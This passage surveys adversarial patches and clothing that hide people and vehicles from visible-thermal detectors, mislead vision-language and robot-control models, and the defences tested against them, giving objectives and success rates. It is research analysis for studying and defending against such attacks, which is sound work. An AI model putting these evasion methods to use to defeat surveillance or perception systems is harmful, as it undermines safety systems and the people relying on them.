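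### Four ways to combine two cameras

RGB-T detectors fall into four types, depending on where the two images meet. Here v is the visible image and t the thermal one.

- Early fusion, f(v, t), merges the images before detection, for example by stacking the three colour channels and the thermal channel into one four-channel image.
- Middle fusion, h(g₁(v), g₂(t)), passes each image through its own layers, merges the resulting features and detects people from the merged features.
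- Late fusion, c(f₁(v), f₂(t)), runs a complete detector on each image and merges the two sets of boxes and scores.
- Independent detectors, f₁(v) and f₂(t), also run separately, but nothing merges their outputs.

With independent detectors, the operator needs a rule for cases where only one finds a person. If the system reports a person whenever either detector finds one, a patch has to defeat both. If both detectors must agree, defeating one is enough, so the second camera makes evasion easier. The attack studies count a success only if both detectors fail, which assumes the first rule. The drawback of that rule is that the system also reports the false detections of both cameras.

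### The independence calculation

Suppose a patch evades each of two detectors 70% of the time, and the failures are independent. If a detection by either one is enough, the patch must evade both, which happens in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases, so the second camera lowers the attacker's success rate by 21 percentage points. If both detectors must agree, the patch only has to evade one of them, and it succeeds in 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 91% of cases.

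The multiplication is valid only for independent failures. In general,

P(both fail) = P(visible fails) × P(thermal fails, given that visible fails)

and the second factor can be much higher than 70%. Take 100 people wearing the patch, of whom each detector finds 30. If the detectors find 30 different people each, together they find 60, and 40 stay hidden. If they find the same 30, then 70 stay hidden and the second camera has added nothing. The true figure can lie anywhere between 40 and 70%.

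The two detectors can fail together even if the attacker doesn't try to make them. Suppose half of the people stand close to the cameras, where the patch fools each detector 95% of the time, and half stand far away, where it fools each 45% of the time. Each detector then fails in 70% of cases overall. If their failures were independent overall, both would fail in 49% of cases. But even if the failures are independent at each distance, both fail in about 55% of cases, because the same people are easy to hide from both. An attacker can raise this figure further by optimising one patch to fool both detectors at once.

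### Patches optimised for both cameras

The unified patch of Wei and colleagues does this with its outline, which appears in both images even though the patch has a uniform surface. For each detector, the program measures progress towards evasion as

d = (clean score − attacked score) / (clean score − threshold)

so d is 0 if the patch has no effect and 1 once the score has dropped to the detection threshold. The program then looks for the outline with the highest value of

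exp( λ · min(d_visible, d_thermal) )

where λ is a constant. Because of the minimum, an outline improves its value only by making progress against whichever detector is resisting better.

On 120 pairs of street images, the patch evaded both YOLOv3 detectors in 73.33% of cases and both Faster R-CNN detectors in 69.17%. When Wei and colleagues replaced the minimum of the two values with their sum, the joint rate on YOLOv3 fell to 50.83%, because the sum let the program concentrate on the easier sensor. The resulting patch still lowered AP by 85.37% on visible images and 66.99% on thermal ones, so a patch can seriously damage each detector's performance yet hide the person from both in only about half of cases. The minimum worked better partly because the two detectors failed on the same pairs more often, and partly because it lowered AP further, by 99.19% on visible images and 74.31% on thermal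 ones.

Circles, squares, rectangles and triangles of the same size in the same places had an average joint rate of 5.23%. The longer journal version, *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023), optimised the patch's position as well as its outline, which raised the rate on YOLOv3 to 83.33%. In physical tests of the original version, the rate was 73.5% for a person facing the cameras indoors, 46.5% at an angle of 30 degrees and 57.0% outdoors.

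*Two-stage optimized unified adversarial patch for attacking visible-infrared cross-modal detectors* (Hu and Shi, 2023) optimises a patch for one sensor at a time. The first stage finds an outline that defeats the thermal detector, and the second fills that outline with colours that defeat the visible detector. The joint attack success rate was 98.17% on YOLOv3 but 50.00% on the transformer DETR. In a physical test on a vehicle, the patch evaded the visible detector in 87.5% of cases and the thermal detector in every case, so the thermal camera gave no extra protection.

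CDUPatch relies on sunlight, which warms dark colours more than light ones. Long and colleagues trained a small network to predict a colour's grey value in a thermal image, so that they could optimise one coloured pattern for both cameras. On their own vehicle dataset, this raised the patch's success rate against YOLOv5 from 41.3% to 69.2% on visible images and from 20.7% to 73.8% on thermal ones.

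CDUPatch reports a main success rate of 71.5% against YOLOv5, exactly the average of the 69.2% and 73.8% for the two sensors. Its 65.2% against YOLOv8 is likewise the average of 63.0% and 67.4%. The published success rates therefore appear to be averages over the two sensors, and the rate at which the patch evaded detection on both is unknown. For YOLOv5, that rate must lie between 43.0% and 69.2%, and it would be 51.1% if detection failures on the two sensors were independent.

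CDUPatch should also be much weaker at night. In Long and colleagues' formula for surface temperature, every colour is at air temperature when there is no sunlight, so the thermal pattern disappears. Yet they report success rates of 63.0 to 73.2% on LLVIP, where 24 of the 26 scenes were recorded at night. Those tests were digital and probably used a thermal contrast that the real patch would not have in the dark.

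### Clothing against all four designs

The RGB-T clothing of 2026 is the only one of these attacks tested on all four designs. Each small square of the clothing either carries a printed colour or appears cold to the thermal camera. An optimisation program sets the type of each square and the colours together, using 3D models of people viewed from all sides. The physical tests used 116 videos of five volunteers, recorded indoors and outdoors at 2 to 15 metres. The table gives the percentage of people each detector missed.

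| Detector | Ordinary clothes, physical | Random pattern, physical | Unified patch, physical | Optimised clothing, digital | Optimised clothing, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 15.2 | 15.6 | 33.4 | 100.0 | 73.5 |
| Middle fusion | 19.6 | 21.5 | 33.3 | 100.0 | 76.5 |
| Late fusion | 15.3 | 15.3 | 27.6 | 99.8 | 79.2 |
| Independent, visible | 9.4 | 8.8 | 21.0 | 98.8 | 61.2 |
| Independent, thermal | 11.6 | 9.7 | 22.2 | 99.4 | 64.4 |

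The average ASR was 99.6% in digital tests and 71.0% in physical ones. The random pattern hid almost no one who would have been detected in ordinary clothes, so nearly all of the effect came from optimisation. The unified patch did much worse than in the study that introduced it, probably because the cameras here viewed it from every direction, while the original method fitted each patch to one person in one pair of images.

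In the physical tests, the three fused detectors missed more people than either of the independent ones. The difference may come from the models rather than from fusion, because the independent detectors were YOLOv11 models and the fused ones came from a different family. The averages also count the independent pair as two separate detectors. The rate at which both detectors in the pair miss the same person is between 25.6 and 61.2%, and would be 39.4% if their failures were statistically independent. Counting the pair once, at this joint rate, would put the physical average over the four designs between 63.7 and 72.6%.

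An unusual fusion design gives limited protection. A pattern optimised against the early-fusion detector hid people from the late-fusion detector in only 11.2% of cases and from the YOLOv11 pair in 1.0%. But a single pattern optimised against all four designs together hid people from each of them in at least 96.2% of cases, and from four other detectors not used in the optimisation in 76.4 to 99.0%. Independence does not explain the YOLOv11 pair's resistance, because patterns optimised against the fused detectors fooled another independent pair, built on Deformable DETR, in 48.6 to 91.8% of cases.

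### When one sensor spoils the result

A fused model weights each image, and it can give too much weight to a damaged one. The clearest evidence comes from crowd counting. In *Adversarial Patch Generation for Visual-Infrared Dense Prediction Tasks via Joint Position-Color Optimization*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) searched for the position and colours of a round patch that would disturb models that produce an output for every part of an image. They tested the patch on one image of each pair and on both.

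The counting model's average error was 13.7 people on clean images, 21.4 with the patch only in the visible image, 36.9 with the patch only in the thermal image and 40.6 with the patch in both. Patching the thermal image alone caused about 86% of the increase in error caused by patching both, even though the visible image was unaltered. The model seems to rely mainly on the thermal image and to have no effective way of detecting when that image is unreliable.

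The other two tasks gave less clear results. One segmentation model, which assigns a category to every pixel, scored 24.4% on clean images and 6.7% under attack, but a randomly placed patch alone lowered its score to 7.0%. On another segmentation model, the random patch lowered the score by about two points and the optimised patch by 51. The attack hardly affected models that merge a visible and a thermal image into a single picture, lowering structural similarity by about 0.01.

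### Breaking the alignment

Early and middle fusion also rely on an object appearing in the same place in both images. Some detectors correct small offsets, but they treat them as a shift of the whole camera view. In *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space*, Zhu, Ming and colleagues (2026) exploited this with CamoShift, a method that moves a single object. It first puts a camouflaged patch on a vehicle in both images. It then removes the vehicle from the thermal image, fills the gap with background and pastes the vehicle back a short distance away. The shift is at most 12, 24 or 48 pixels in each direction, depending on the vehicle's size.

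The program chooses the shift to lower the detector's confidence, make the visible and thermal features less similar at the original position, and flatten the combined response so that no clear peak marks the vehicle. On COMO, a detector with a module for correcting offsets, the camouflaged patch alone had an ASR of 44.2%. Adding the shift raised it to 60.2%, and a loss that balances strength against camouflage raised it to 64.2%.

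In these figures, an attack counts as a success only if the detector finds nothing at either the original or the shifted position. Against YOLOv8, the ASR was 78.4% under this stricter rule and 93.7% under the usual one, because the detector often still found the vehicle at its shifted position.

CamoShift is better evidence about fusion than about what an attacker can do, because a patch cannot move a car's thermal image several pixels to one side. Zhu and colleagues say the shift represents mismatches in moving scenes, which arise when the two cameras differ in exposure time, frame rate or readout. An attacker would not normally control any of these. Zhu and colleagues did not test the shift without a patch, so it is unclear how much harm such a mismatch would do by itself.

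*MEC-Patch* (Huang, Nie and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, makes the visible and thermal images conflict at a fixed position. The patch, built in simulation, consists of cells that can have similar colours but different emissivities, so a surface that looks uniform in the visible image can have a high-contrast pattern in the thermal one. Two materials at the same temperature emit power in the ratio of their emissivities, ε₁/ε₂, whatever that temperature is. Huang and colleagues therefore expect the pattern to survive changes in the weather better than one that depends on heating or cooling.

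That argument leaves out reflected heat. A thermal camera receives roughly

ε σ T_s⁴ + (1 − ε) σ T_e⁴

from an opaque surface at temperature T_s in surroundings at temperature T_e. If the two temperatures are equal, the sum is σT⁴ for every emissivity, and the pattern vanishes. Huang and colleagues limit their claim to objects warmer than their surroundings, but the contrast would also weaken as the two temperatures approach each other.

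MEC-Patch had an attack success rate of 64.1 to 86.1% on three datasets and 53.5 to 59.0% in simulated scenes that included snow, desert and a city at night. As with CDUPatch, these do not appear to be joint rates. A joint rate cannot exceed the lower of the two single-sensor rates measured on the same images. The patch evaded YOLOv5 on 64.2% of visible images and 76.8% of thermal ones, but the main results for YOLOv5 range from 72.0 to 86.1%.

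### Defences tested on two-sensor models

Most of these studies include a short defence test. The table lists attack success rates (ASRs) in per cent. It uses the joint rate for the unified and two-stage patches and the stricter rate for CamoShift.

| Attack and detector | Defence | Undefended | Defended | Did the attacker re-optimise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified patch, YOLOv3 | Spatial smoothing | 73.33 | 64.17 | Not stated |
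| Unified patch, YOLOv3 | Adversarial training | 73.33 | 50.00 | Not stated |
| Two-stage patch, YOLOv3 | Adversarial training | 98.17 | 68.31 | Yes, judging by the query counts |
| Two-stage patch, YOLOv3 | Watermarking, location known | 98.17 | 33.72 | Apparently not |
| CamoShift, YOLOv8 | Adversarial training | 78.4 | 52.1 | Not stated |
| CamoShift, YOLOv8 | Feature denoising | 78.4 | 73.3 | Not stated |
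| CamoShift, YOLOv8 | Input purification | 78.4 | 74.5 | Not stated |

Adversarial training lowered the ASR by 23 to 30 points in all three studies, but at least half of the attacks still succeeded. The result for the two-stage patch is the most informative because the attacker apparently repeated the search against the retrained detectors. Hu and Shi report that this search needed an average of 401 queries, compared with 43 before retraining. They retrained both detectors on five patched images for every clean one. The visible detector's reported accuracy rose from 81.6% to 93.8%, so if the two figures are comparable, the extra training itself may also have helped that detector.

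Watermarking did better still, but Hu and Shi told the program where the patch was. They repaired the visible and thermal images separately and counted the defence as successful if either detector then found the target. A second sensor helps in this arrangement because only one of the two repairs needs to work. Hu and Shi report single-sensor rates after the repair of 57.69% on thermal images and 44.87% on visible ones, but these come from a different dataset, so they cannot show whether the failures were independent.

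Filters helped little here, as in the tests on single images. DIFFender did much better against the unified patch, but that test used only the thermal detector.

The RGB-T clothing kept an ASR of at least 70% against eight defences: adversarial training, four filters (total variation minimisation, bit squeezing, JPEG compression and pixel masking) and the patch detectors PAD, NAPGuard and Jedi. The paper's main text does not break down the results by defence or sensor, or mention optimising the clothing against any of the defences. If the 70% refers to digital tests, the best defence may have lowered the ASR by almost 30 points. If it refers to physical tests, where the undefended average was 71.0%, the defences had almost no effect.

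In the crowd-counting study, JPEG compression lowered the average error under attack from 40.6 to 30.1 people, and a median filter lowered it to 30.2. Each removed nearly two-fifths of the error that the patch had added. The study also tested detecting attacked images by comparing the model's predicted crowd map with the true one. This caught 22% of them, but a defender could not use it in practice because the true map would be unknown. Li and colleagues report no tests of patches re-optimised against a defence.

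The experiments on CDUPatch include no defence. *MEC-Patch* mentions training detectors for "defense baselines" but reports no results for them.

### Defending a tracker's balance between sensors

An RGB-T tracker follows one object through a video. It receives the object's position in the first frame and searches for the object in each later frame, usually near where it last found it. One mistake can lead to others because the tracker starts its next search in the wrong place.

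SFPT, a defence presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, cleans the tracker's features instead of its images. It aligns the features with language descriptions, presumably because a patch can change an object's colours and grey values without changing which description fits it. It also estimates the reliability of each sensor and adjusts the sensor's influence accordingly. In its simplest form, such a weighting is

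F = w · F_visible + (1 − w) · F_thermal

where F_visible and F_thermal are the features from the two cameras and w is between 0 and 1. If a patch damages only the thermal features, a high w limits the harm. This is the adjustment that the crowd-counting model failed to make.

Reweighting cannot give a clean result if the patch damages both sets of features, whatever the value of w. If the attacker can manipulate the reliability estimate, reweighting increases the damage. For example, a tracker that normally weights the sensors equally but mistakenly sets w to 0.2 gives damaged thermal features 80% of the influence instead of 50%.

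ACAttack, which Xinyu Xiang and colleagues presented at CVPR 2025, targets this balance between the sensors. Huang and colleagues describe it as separating the responses of the two modalities and using a loss that covers both space and time, so that the interference continues as the scene changes. It is a natural test for SFPT because it targets a mechanism that part of the defence depends on.

ACAttack appeared about half a year before SFPT, so its published results concern trackers without this defence. It is unclear whether SFPT can withstand ACAttack. Running the existing attack on a tracker with SFPT would be only a static test. An adaptive test would also optimise the patch through SFPT's language alignment and reliability estimate, to find out whether an attacker can make a damaged sensor appear reliable.

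### Cross-sensor consistency checks

Fusion combines the evidence from two cameras, whereas a consistency check looks for contradictions between them. The simplest check compares the boxes from two independent detectors. If one finds a person where the other finds nobody, the system raises an alarm or flags the area for a closer look.

A consistency check between the two detectors can expose a patch designed for a single sensor, but not one that defeats both, because two empty results agree. Its usefulness therefore also depends on how often both detectors fail together. In the physical tests of the RGB-T clothing, the visible detector missed 61.2% of wearers and the thermal detector 64.4%. Depending on how much those failures overlapped, exactly one detector failed for anywhere from 3.2% to 74.4% of wearers, so a check could have caught almost none of the attacks or most of them.

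A more sensitive check would compare features instead of final boxes. One common measure is the cosine similarity

s = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where a and b are the visible and thermal features at the same position. It works only if the network has learned to give the two cameras comparable features. CamoShift deliberately lowers this quantity, so it ought to leave a trace that a defender could detect. MEC-Patch might leave one as well, if its thermal pattern has no counterpart in the photograph. An attacker who knew about the check could instead favour patches that keep the similarity high, perhaps at some cost in strength. None of the visible-thermal attack studies described here reports testing a consistency check.

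The main practical difficulty is that the two detectors often disagree when there is no attack. The visible detector missed people in ordinary clothes in 9.4% of cases, and the thermal detector missed them in 11.6%. Depending on how much these misses overlapped, the detectors would have disagreed in between 2.2% and 21.0% of cases, or about 19% if the misses were independent.

Some disagreements come from geometry. Two cameras side by side view an object from slightly different positions, which shifts it between the images by about

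shift = f · B / Z

pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels, B the distance between the cameras and Z the distance to the object. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 10 centimetres apart, the shift is 20 pixels at 5 metres and 2 pixels at 50 metres, so no single correction suits both distances. Differences in timing add to the problem. If one camera records its image 40 milliseconds after the other, a car crossing the view at 15 metres per second has moved 60 centimetres, or 30 pixels at a distance of 20 metres. A check that tolerates 30 pixels would also tolerate many of the shifts that CamoShift uses.

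The sensors' resolution also matters. The equipment in Hu and Shi's physical tests recorded visible images of 1440 × 1080 pixels and thermal images of 160 × 120. If both cover the same view, a person 45 pixels tall in the visible image is only 5 pixels tall in the thermal image, and the thermal detector will probably miss them.

Light and weather cause longer disagreements between the two detectors. Hu and Shi note that visible detectors can fail completely in the dark, and that thermal detectors struggle when a target is about as warm as its surroundings. Glare and fog can also hide a person from the visible camera while the thermal camera still records them. Waiting a few frames before raising an alarm would not prevent false alarms at night, because the darkness lasts for hours. The system could ignore the visible camera after sunset, but an attacker would then only have to deceive the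 thermal detector.

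## Vision-language and robot-control models

A language component relies on the same image as the rest of the model, so unlike a second camera, it adds no evidence about the scene. If a patch corrupts the information from that image, the language component can turn it into a fluent but false description.

### How an image becomes words

A CLIP model classifies an image by comparing it with a short description of each category, such as "a photo of a person". An image encoder turns the image into a list of numbers called features, and a text encoder does the same for each description. The model chooses the category whose description has features with the highest cosine similarity to those of the image.

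In models that write sentences, such as LLaVA, the encoder divides the image into small squares and produces a list of features for each. A component called a projector converts these lists into visual tokens, which have the same format as the words of the user's question. The language model processes the visual tokens and the question together and generates the answer one word or word fragment at a time.

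Classification, captioning and question answering can all use the same encoder. If a patch makes the encoder's features for a person resemble those of something else, the error can spread to all three tasks. The attacker then doesn't need to know what the user will ask.

An attack may harm the three tasks to different degrees. CLIP's classifier uses a single summary of the whole image, whereas a captioning model typically uses the features of the individual squares. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested CLIPure, a defence that cleans only the summary. In one test, CLIPure raised classification accuracy under attack from 0% to 80.1% but left LLaVA's captions almost as bad as without a defence.

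### UCGP, a universal patch for infrared models

The patch that made a model identify a person as a "zebra" is Hu and colleagues' Universal Curved-Grid Patch (UCGP), a pattern of connected dark curves that stays the same for every image. The attacker can read the encoder's features but not its weights or gradients. Hu and colleagues intend this setting for security audits of models that expose or log their features.

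The attacker's program first collects the features of clean images of people. It calculates their average μ and the main directions in which they vary, for example with pose, size or thermal contrast. If the columns of a matrix U hold these directions and z′ is the feature list of a patched image, the program looks for a patch that makes

r = ‖ (I − UUᵀ)(z′ − μ) ‖²

as large as possible on average. Multiplying by I − UUᵀ removes the ordinary variation among people, so r measures only the unusual part of the change. A second term rewards patches that change which images have similar features, and a third limits the patch's area and its contrast with the surroundings. The program never aims for a particular label such as "zebra".

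Hu and colleagues tested the patch on 300 images and four encoders adapted to infrared. They compared it with three earlier infrared attack patterns, which they optimised for the same task. The table gives the percentage of people that each model labelled as something else.

| Encoder | UCGP | Best earlier pattern |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 94.33 | 22.67 |
| OpenCLIP | 61.67 | 34.00 |
| EVA-CLIP | 48.00 | 27.67 |
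| Meta-CLIP | 34.33 | 20.67 |

Covering part of the body explains little of this, since a version of the patch with a random layout had an attack success rate (ASR) of only 5.33% on OpenAI CLIP.

Meta-CLIP may be less robust than the table suggests. A patch optimised on OpenAI CLIP succeeded 51.15% of the time against Meta-CLIP, compared with 34.33% for the patch optimised on Meta-CLIP itself. Another patch, optimised on Meta-CLIP with images from a thermal tracking dataset, reached 70.21% on the original test images. The original search therefore did not find much stronger patches that exist, so its success rates are lower limits on what an attacker could achieve.

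Hu and colleagues used GPT-5 to score captions and answers from six models on a scale of 0 to 100. Without the patch, captions scored 63 to 73 and answers scored 52 to 71. The patch lowered caption scores by 15 to 20 points and answer scores by 16 to 23 points. These drops are smaller than the near-total failure of the OpenAI CLIP classifier, perhaps because a caption can misidentify the person and still describe the rest of the scene correctly.

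Most of the test images were ordinary photographs converted to infrared by computer, but the patch also worked on real thermal recordings. When Hu and colleagues optimised and tested the patch on the same dataset, its ASR against OpenAI CLIP was 96.46% on LLVIP and 100% on FLIR. In physical tests, the ASR averaged 70.76% indoors, at 6.2 to 11.0 metres, and 73.96% outdoors, at 7.8 to 12.6 metres. These averages are less certain than they would be with the same number of independent images, because the frames were taken at three per second from continuous videos of about 80 to 90 seconds, and neighbouring frames look much alike.

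### Repairing the image and retraining the model

Hu and colleagues tested the watermarking defence and adversarial training against UCGP. The watermarking defence finds influential pixels and fills them in from their surroundings.

| Defence | Patch used in the test | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 94.33 |
| Repair, patch location unknown | Original | 45.33 |
| Repair, patch location known | Original | 24.67 |
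| Adversarial training | Original | 15.33 |
| Adversarial training | Optimised again on the retrained model | 78.00 |

The repair more than halved the attack's success rate even when it had to locate the patch itself. Giving it the location lowered the rate by another 21 percentage points, so much of the remaining weakness came from errors in locating the patch.

Adversarial training gave the best result against the original patch, but most of the benefit disappeared when the attacker optimised a new one. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 300 images, and at that size the difference between 15.33% and 78.00% is far too large to be due to chance.

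Hu and colleagues re-optimised the patch only against the retrained model, so the table does not show that repair is the stronger defence. An attacker who included the repair step when optimising the patch might also recover much of the lost success rate.

Hu and colleagues report no accuracy on clean images for either defence. This matters especially for the retrained model, because they retrained it on images whose labels included "person". A model can do well on such images by answering "person" more often, whatever the image contains, and this would also lower the ASR. Testing the retrained model on clean images of dogs and cars would show whether it does this. They tested the defences only on classification, so the effect of either one on captions, answers or the physical videos is unknown.

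### What adapter training may contribute

Hu and colleagues did not retrain the whole model. They kept its original weights fixed and trained only small additions called adapters, using a method known as low-rank adaptation (LoRA). If a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, the adapted layer computes

Wx + BAx

where A reduces x to a short list of r numbers and B expands this list to full length again. For a layer with 1,024 inputs and outputs, W has 1,048,576 adjustable numbers. With r = 8, A and B together have 16,384, which makes training much cheaper.

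This may have made the protection shallow, although the study did not test the idea. The adapter's correction depends on x only through the r numbers in Ax. During training, A could learn to respond to the particular change that the original patch causes, and B could learn to cancel it. A new patch could then change x while leaving Ax almost the same, so the adapter would barely respond, and the vulnerable original weights would still be there. A real model has adapters in many layers, so the limit is looser than this single-layer argument implies.

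The training images may explain the failure more simply than the adapters do. The images carried randomly transformed copies of the UCGP patch, and Hu and colleagues do not describe updating the patch as the model learned. Retraining every weight on the same images might have failed in the same way. The universal cold patch gained less than nine points when its designers re-optimised it against a retrained YOLOv3, but that experiment differed in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the adapters. Retraining one model twice on the same images, once through adapters and once in full, would show what the adapters contributed.

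### Masking patches for driving models

Most defences for visible-light models don't involve retraining, partly because large models are expensive to retrain. *NutVLM* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence for vision-language models that interpret driving scenes. It masks patches and handles faint whole-image noise by changing the text instruction.

NutVLM first has to work out which kind of attack it faces. It extends NutNet, the network that masks any piece of an image it reproduces badly. A patch concentrates the reproduction errors in one place, whereas faint noise spreads them across the image. NutVLM measures this with

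C = S · (1 − H)^0.8

where S is the share of the total error in the largest connected area of high error. H is the entropy of the errors, scaled so that it is close to 1 when they are evenly spread. If C is high, NutVLM covers the suspicious area with grey. If the errors are large but C is low, it assumes faint noise and searches for extra words that bring the instruction closer to the image. These words need not make sense. One published example contains the fragments "pleasedel" and "remncar".

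Peng and colleagues tested the masking on Dolphins, a driving model, with patches digitally placed on traffic signs. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 0 to 100.

| Defence | No patch | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 3 | Strength 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.57 | 52.46 | 52.36 | 51.14 | 50.86 |
| NutVLM | 56.07 | 58.82 | 56.86 | 56.14 | 53.64 |

Even at full strength, the patches lowered the undefended model's score by less than five points. With NutVLM, the model scored higher on signs with the weakest patch than on signs with no patch. A grey mask cannot add information about a sign, so the scores probably vary by a few points for reasons unrelated to the attack. This makes the average improvement of 3.83 points hard to interpret.

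Adding words to the instruction worked less well against patches than masking did, with an average score of 54.01 compared with 56.31. The average with no defence was 52.48, and covering the patch with a warning sign lowered it to 49.18. Peng and colleagues think the sign distracted the model.

NutVLM often misjudges the type of attack. On APRICOT, a collection of photographs of printed patches, it flagged 85.6% of images as attacked but identified only 59.8% as containing a patch. It would have treated about a quarter of the images as noisy, changing the instruction but masking nothing. The published accuracy and F1 scores are consistent with a test set containing only attacked images, so this test gives no false-alarm rate. On driving images, which included clean ones, it chose the right category 71.89% of the time.

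Peng and colleagues call their main attack "adaptive" because it is tailored to driving models. They report no attack optimised against NutVLM itself, so all these results are static. The complete system processed only 0.44 images per second, which is too slow for emergency braking. The language model caused most of the delay, since removing the search for extra words raised the rate only to 0.46.

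### Purifiers tested on faint noise

Fu and colleagues' defence, DiffCAP, adapts DiffPure to vision-language models. DiffPure adds the same amount of noise to every image, which can be too little to counter a strong attack or can degrade the image needlessly when the attack is weak. DiffCAP chooses the amount separately for each image.

1. It adds a small amount of noise to the image.
2. It computes the image's features and compares them with the features from before this step.
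3. It repeats these steps until the cosine similarity between consecutive feature lists reaches about 0.96.
4. It removes the noise with a diffusion model.

DiffCAP relies on the idea that an attacked image's features are unstable and settle once the added noise masks the attack. On a set of everyday photographs, an attack that changed each pixel by at most 4 of 255 levels lowered LLaVA's caption score from 115.5 to 3.1. The score measures agreement with captions written by people and can exceed 100. DiffCAP raised it to 116.9 and took 1.1 seconds per image, while DiffPure raised it to 105.0 and took 2.3 seconds. On questions about text in the image, DiffCAP lowered accuracy on clean images from 37.1% to 28.3%, presumably because denoising blurs small letters.

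Fu and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks of up to 8 levels, using BPDA to compute gradients through the defence and averaging them over three random runs. LLaVA's caption score under attack was still 114.9, compared with 125.9 on clean versions of the same images without a defence. However, the attack may have been weak, because averaging should help an attacker against a random defence, but on another model the caption score was slightly higher with averaging (83.4) than without it (79.9). With only 100 images per dataset, that difference could be chance.

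Fu and colleagues tested DiffCAP on faint whole-image changes, not patches, and their own theory suggests why patches would be harder. They prove that noise of strength σ restores the original label if

σ > 2‖ε‖ / ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

Here ‖ε‖ is the size of the attacker's change, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. When noise is added to the clean image, the correct label has probability at least p₁, and every other label has probability at most p₂. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. The required noise is therefore proportional to the size of the change.

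A patch that covers 5% of the image and changes each pixel there by half the full range has a ‖ε‖ about seven times as large as a change of 4 levels at every pixel, so DiffCAP would need about seven times as much noise to counter it. That much noise would also hide the scene and bring p₁ and p₂ closer together, which raises the amount of noise needed even further. DiffCAP might not even add enough noise to weaken the patch. If the patch dominates the features and survives the first few steps, the features could look stable and DiffCAP would stop too early.

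*Fighting Fire with Fire (F3)* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses noise to counter the changes that attacks make to a model's attention, the weights that determine how much each visual token contributes to the first word of the answer. Zhang and colleagues found that adding random noise to an attacked image moves these weights back towards their normal values, although the answer usually stays wrong. F3 uses the weights from the noisy copy as a target. It calculates how to change each pixel of the attacked image to bring its weights closer to the target, then changes the pixels in that direction by up to 32 levels. The result looks noisier than the attacked image but produces better answers.

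An attack lowered InstructBLIP's question-answering score from 75.95 to 24.88, and the F3 defence raised it to 54.74. On clean images, F3 lowered the score from 75.95 to 63.26, a large loss if attacks are rare. Answering with F3 took about four times as long as with no defence. In the same comparison, DiffPure took roughly 50 times as long but scored higher under attack (61.64, against 52.52 for F3).

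In an adaptive test averaged over ten random runs, LLaVA scored 60.23 with F3 and 43.08 with random resizing and padding, the best of three simpler defences. With F3, it scored only 54.92 in the non-adaptive test, but the attacker there could change each pixel by up to 16 levels, compared with 8 in the adaptive test. The lower score is therefore not evidence that knowing the defence made the attack weaker.

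These experiments also used changes spread over the whole image. F3's target could be misleading against a patch, because random noise leaves a high-contrast patch visible. The noisy copy might therefore draw the model's attention to the patch, as the attacked image does.

### Suppressing a patch's effect inside a robot model

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A patch can do more lasting harm here than in a single photograph, because the robot has to continue from wherever a wrong movement leaves it.

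Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *Detect and Suppress*, leave the image alone and change the model's internal calculations. They first trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each internal state h as a combination of a few active features. By switching a patch on and off during a task, they found one feature whose activity closely followed the patch. They also trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to estimate from the internal state whether a patch is present. When the probe detects a patch, the defence replaces h with

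h − λ z d

where z is the feature's activity, d is its direction in the internal state, and λ sets how much of it to remove. The best values of λ were 0.2 to 0.3, so the defence weakens the feature without removing it.

Horiba and colleagues tested two models, π0.5 and SmolVLA, on ten simulated tasks. The patch was optimised to make the robot's movements deviate from the correct ones. It either appeared for ten frames at a time or stayed in view. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the robot completed its task.

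| Patch | π0.5: no defence | π0.5: defended | SmolVLA: no defence | SmolVLA: defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4 | 54.6 | 41.4 | 36.6 |
| Three appearances | 46.8 | 49.2 | 18.6 | 19.6 |
| Ten appearances | 26.0 | 32.4 | 6.2 | 7.6 |
| Always visible | 12.4 | 9.0 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

Of the four improvements against patches that appeared briefly, only π0.5's 6.4-point gain is hard to attribute to chance, given 500 attempts per figure. When the patch stayed in view, the defence made results slightly worse. Even perfect detection did not help, and π0.5's success rate fell to 7.4%, so the correction itself was the problem. This is a serious limitation because a printed patch near a robot's workspace could easily stay in view for the whole task.

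The defence worked much better against a picture of a robot gripper that was not optimised as an attack. Ten appearances of this picture lowered π0.5's success rate to 4.4%, and the defence raised it to 33.6%. Horiba and colleagues had trained the probe on the same picture, so the result shows how well the defence works against a known image.

The attacker optimised the patch against the robot model but not against the defence. An adaptive attacker could also penalise patches that raise the probe's score. The probe is a linear function of the model's internal state, so it would give an attacker with access to that model a useful gradient.

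### Thermal tests

Of these studies, only UCGP tested a defence on infrared images. Peng, Fu, Zhang, Horiba and their colleagues all used visible-light images or simulated colour scenes.

DiffCAP and NutVLM would probably need changes to work with thermal cameras. DiffCAP uses a diffusion model trained on ordinary photographs, as did the original version of DIFFender, which was hardly usable on thermal images. NutVLM probably shares NutNet's difficulty with flat grey patches, although it might detect UCGP's many curves more easily.

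Horiba and colleagues' probe might also miss thermal patches. After training on the optimised colour patch, it flagged every patch of random noise but only 5.74% of plain white patches and 2.17% of plain black ones. The plain patches were not attacks, so there was no need to flag them, but the result suggests that the probe responds to texture. F3 would be the easiest method to try against UCGP, since it requires neither a separate image generator nor examples of patches.

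### Attackers who see only the answer

*Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (Ai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes HardPatch, an attack that uses only the text of the model's answers. Unlike UCGP, it doesn't need the encoder's features, and it uses no confidence scores or gradients either. Keeping the features secret may therefore not be enough to defend a model.

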